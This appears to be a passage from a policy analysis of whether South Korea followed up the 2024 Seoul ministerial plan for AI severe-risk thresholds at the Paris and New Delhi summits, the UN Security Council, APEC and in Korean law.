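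Korea's one safety ambition for Paris was to take over leadership of the international network of safety institutes. Yoo announced a few days before the summit that Korea would propose this, according to *South Korea seeks to lead global AI safety institute network, minister says* (Choonsik Yoo, 2025). Leading the network would have put Korea in a good position to work on thresholds, since one of the network's tracks dealt with assessing the risks of advanced AI. But by July its members had still not agreed on a leader.

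### The Paris statement

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the final statement of the AI Action Summit (2025). They agreed on six priorities, including wider access to AI, fair competition, jobs and sustainability. They launched a platform for AI in the public interest and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. In a short paragraph on safety near the end, they praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to international cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there".

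In the Paris statement, governments undertook to keep working on risks to "information integrity", such as false or manipulated content. They did not mention chemical or biological weapons, systems that evade human oversight, or thresholds. Officials may still have discussed thresholds in Paris, since the statement records only what governments could agree on. If so, they did not agree even to postpone the work to the next summit.

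Asia Business Daily saw more continuity, describing the Paris statement as a set of concrete plans based on Seoul's values of safety, innovation and inclusion. Its three examples were the public-interest platform, the energy observatory and a network to monitor AI's effect on jobs. These fit innovation and inclusion well, but none is about severe risks.

Six of the 27 countries behind the Seoul ministerial statement did not sign in Paris: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Asia Business Daily reported that the British and Americans saw the text as regulatory. Their absence mattered for thresholds because any threshold would have had to cover the most capable American models, and because Britain had done the most to promote the plan. Of the two Seoul co-hosts, only Korea signed. China, which had not joined the ministerial statement, also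 signed.

An analysis on the website of eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on digital trade, counted the end of the focus on AI risk among the Paris summit's achievements, though it acknowledged that the summit's text was more modest than the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. If the Korean government wanted to stay in line with the other signatories, it had little reason to bring up thresholds again.

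### The Security Council debate

Seven months later, in September 2025, Korea could set an agenda itself as president of the UN Security Council. It held a temporary seat on the Council in 2024 and 2025, and the presidency rotates monthly. Korea chose AI as the topic of its main event. The United Kingdom had held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 24 September 2025 Lee Jae-myung became the first Korean president to chair a Council meeting.

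The ministers' concern about weapons would have suited the Council's debate, since the Council itself adopted Resolution 1540 and the ministers in Seoul had stressed the importance of "multilateral discussion". Korea's ambassador to the UN set out the plan for the debate in a paper for the other members, *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (Cha, 2025). He warned that people could misuse AI to design new weapons of mass destruction, and asked governments what the most urgent risks of misuse were and how the Council could help.

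Cha began his account of Korea's own record with military AI. Korea had co-hosted a summit on it in Seoul in 2024 and co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution. He then gave one sentence to the AI Seoul Summit and the Seoul Declaration. He left out the ministerial statement, although its passages on weapons and human control were far more relevant to the Council's work than anything in the leaders' declaration.

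The subject came up at the meeting anyway. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, Secretary-General António Guterres said AI must never make prohibited weapons easier to obtain or use. Bengio, whom Korea had invited to speak, warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to develop and that people could lose control of advanced systems. He said more than 200 experts, former heads of state and Nobel laureates had called that week for international "red lines" against unacceptable AI risks. He also wanted technology to verify compliance, because countries that do not trust one another will only keep an agreement they can check.

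A red line is stricter than the thresholds the ministers had in mind, because nobody may cross it, whereas a model above a threshold may be acceptable with good safeguards. Someone still has to decide where to set either one. Bengio was asking the Council, chaired by South Korea, for something close to what the ministers had planned to develop at the summit South Korea co-hosted 16 months earlier.

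President Lee also warned of AI's dangers in *President Lee Jae Myung's address at UN Security Council open debate* (Lee, 2025), borrowing computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's image of AI as a cute tiger cub that might grow into a companion or a predator that devours people. According to TRT World's *South Korea calls on UNSC, global community to unite* (2025), he called for the responsible use of AI, wanted the Council to help organise a common response, and announced a global initiative to make AI benefit humanity.

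South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave its account of the month in *Republic of Korea Demonstrates Leadership in International Peace and Security* (2025). It counted 83 speakers over three days and highlighted Korea's contributions on AI in the military. The three resolutions it listed as Korean achievements dealt with sanctions on Sudan, missing persons in Iraq and Kuwait, and a force against gangs in Haiti. It did not mention the AI Seoul Summit or any text that came out of the AI debate.

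It would be unfair to blame Korea for the lack of a resolution. A debate in which 83 speakers each have about three minutes is a poor place to negotiate one, and any of the five permanent members could have vetoed it. But Korea could have mentioned the ministerial statement in the paper, or asked governments what had become of the thresholds, without anyone's consent.

### APEC in Gyeongju

Korea also chaired the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in 2025, and the forum's leaders met in Gyeongju that autumn. Lee used the Security Council debate to announce what Korea would push for at APEC, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Korean President to Preside Over Security Council Open Debate*. Bae later mentioned an "APEC AI initiative" alongside the Seoul summit as something Korea could build on to take a lead in AI governance. The remark suggests that the minister connected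 the two, but finding out whether the initiative covers severe risks would require checking its text.

APEC was a poor substitute for the summits. It is an economic forum that works by consensus, and its 21 members include China and Russia. Only 11 of the 27 countries behind the ministerial statement belong to it, and Britain, France and India do not. But the United States, which had not signed the Paris text, is a member. Although APEC could not have adopted thresholds for everyone who had met in Seoul, Korea could have used the APEC meeting in Gyeongju to test whether the United States and China would discuss a narrow question such as AI and chemical weapons.

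### New Delhi

The next summit in the series took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Like France, the previous host, India had signed the Seoul ministerial statement, which included the plan for thresholds. *AI Impact Summit 2026*, from the Embassy of India in Seoul, presented the meeting as building on the British, Korean and French summits while "advancing new priorities".

The new priorities dominated the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), in which 89 countries and organisations dealt with seven subjects, including access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy. In a section on "secure and trusted AI", they recognised the importance of security, voluntary industry-led measures and suitable policy frameworks, and welcomed a shared online collection of tools and tests. They did not mention severe risks, frontier AI, thresholds or any earlier summit.

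| | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Example of a severe risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Systems that evade human oversight | Example of a severe risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
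| Thresholds | Plan to identify them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Earlier summits | Bletchley | Bletchley and Seoul | None |

This time the United Kingdom and the United States signed. Of the countries behind the ministerial statement, only Nigeria and Turkey are missing from the list of signatories. It seems likely that the United States found a text without obligations easier to accept than the Paris one. If so, fewer countries might have signed in India if the text had included a paragraph on thresholds.

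The omission was already present in a draft of 10 February, which reached EU delegations as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) and is almost identical to the final text. The Council's secretariat called it a revised version, so a government could have proposed stronger language earlier without success. The draft does not record which country asked for what.

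Bae led the Korean delegation. Before leaving, he described the summit as a chance to lead in AI governance and extend Korea's "AI diplomacy" to developing countries, according to The Korea Times (2026). He planned to discuss Korean chips, the AI Basic Act, an "AI basic society" in which everyone has access to AI's benefits, and digital transformation in health care, manufacturing and education. IANS's *Science minister shares S. Korea's AI vision at India Impact Summit* (2026) reports that in New Delhi he presented Korea's policies on AI transformation and its experience with the Act, and met Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but it does not mention thresholds.

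On 20 February Bae was a chair again, leading a meeting of the Council of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, with Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo (OECD, *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs*, 2026). Singapore and Korea had both signed the ministerial statement, and their safety institutes were already testing AI agents together, so they were probably as well placed as any two governments to revive the plan for thresholds on a small scale. The partnership describes its mission as AI that is centred on people, promotes growth, and is safe, secure and trustworthy, which allows for work on thresholds but doesn't call for it.

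### Korean work on thresholds at home

A Korean proposal could also have come from a working group or a research paper between the summits. None turned up in English-language news, but that is weak evidence that no proposal was made. A paper by MSIT or Korea AISI would probably be in Korean, and officials often exchange such papers without announcing them.

Korea's closest equivalent to a threshold for severe risks is in Article 32 of the AI Basic Act. Officials presented the duty it imposes as the world's first legal safety obligation for frontier AI, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge of AI policy at MSIT, said the government had approached it "from the most basic level of global consensus". The newspaper also reported that, as of January 2026, the government believed no existing model in Korea or abroad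 met the criteria.

That view is hard to reconcile with estimates that a few American models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Officials either doubted these rough estimates or thought the models failed one of the decree's other two tests, on state-of-the-art technology and on the breadth of the risk. If they thought the models failed the risk test, MSIT had in effect judged that none of the world's most powerful models posed a risk broad and serious enough to count. The ministers wanted thresholds for this kind of judgement, but the newspaper gives no evidence or method behind it.

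The compute figure cannot replace such a judgement, because the ministers wanted to define what a model can do, whatever its size.

Korean officials and experts were still discussing such limits in the autumn of 2026. On 1 October the National AI Strategy Committee held a seminar on whether to slow the development of AI, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had warned in September that the technology might advance beyond human control. According to *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (서, 2026), an inews24 article, Choi Dae-seon of Soongsil University argued that the law's two categories, high-impact AI and models above a set level of compute, could not adequately manage the risks of frontier AI. Lee Han-ul of the security firm AIM Intelligence wanted Korea to be able to evaluate and control dangerous models on its own while also working with other countries.

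Others put Korean capability first. Kim Sung-hoon, head of Upstage, one of the three teams left in the government's model competition, thought Korea should develop AI that improves itself before considering a slowdown or safeguards in line with global trends. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice chair, said Korea needed safe frontier AI capability to become one of the top three AI powers. The report on the seminar does not mention the Seoul plan for thresholds, which would have been a ready-made Korean starting point for working with other countries.

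Their reasoning has some merit, since a country that cannot test advanced models has little to contribute to an agreement about them. But the order Kim proposes is risky, because Korea would decide how much danger is too much only after building a model that might be too dangerous. The ministers in Seoul had planned to decide that first.

### Passed on to the next host, or dropped

One explanation for what happened is that each summit host chooses its own subjects, and Korea's duty ended when it handed over to France. The ministers tied their plan to the French summit, and Lee promised to carry the results there. France and India had both signed the ministerial statement and were free to put thresholds in their own texts. France chose open models, jobs and energy instead, and India chose access and growth. On this view, Korea attended and signed as a former host normally does, and the praise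 for Seoul in the Paris statement shows that the handover went smoothly.

Korea's circumstances also count in its favour. Korea AISI opened with eight people, only eleven weeks before the Paris summit. From December 2024 the country was in a political crisis, after President Yoon declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. Britain had an older institute and was better placed to write a first draft. Korea also had no frontier developer whose test results could have served as evidence.

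The plan's wording weakens this defence. The ministers hoped to develop proposals "in advance of the AI Action Summit in France", which meant during the nine months before Paris, when Korea and Britain were still the latest hosts. France could not have inherited that work as a task for its own summit. All 28 signatories shared responsibility for it, but the two co-chairs were the natural ones to remind the others.

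Korea's follow-up on other subjects is also evidence that it let the plan lapse. It promoted low-power chips in Paris and tried to lead the network of safety institutes, and Lee had promised follow-up on both in Seoul. It spoke about its military AI summit when in New York, and about the AI Basic Act in Paris and New Delhi. Korean ministers and diplomats carried subjects from one meeting to the next when they cared about them, and there is no public sign that they did so with thresholds. Bae mentioned the Seoul summit before the New Delhi one, but to support Korea's claim to leadership.

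The rotation of summit hosts explains well why the Paris and New Delhi texts do not mention the promised thresholds, since Korea controlled neither text. It does not explain why no proposal appeared before Paris or why Korea did not return to the subject when it chaired the Security Council. The second explanation fits those facts better, though the same criticism applies to most other signatories, including Britain.

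This judgement would change if records showed that South Korea sent the French organisers a paper on thresholds in the winter of 2024, or that Korean delegates proposed wording in Paris or New Delhi that other governments struck out. Such records could exist in the files of MSIT or the foreign ministry, and a member of the National Assembly could ask for them.
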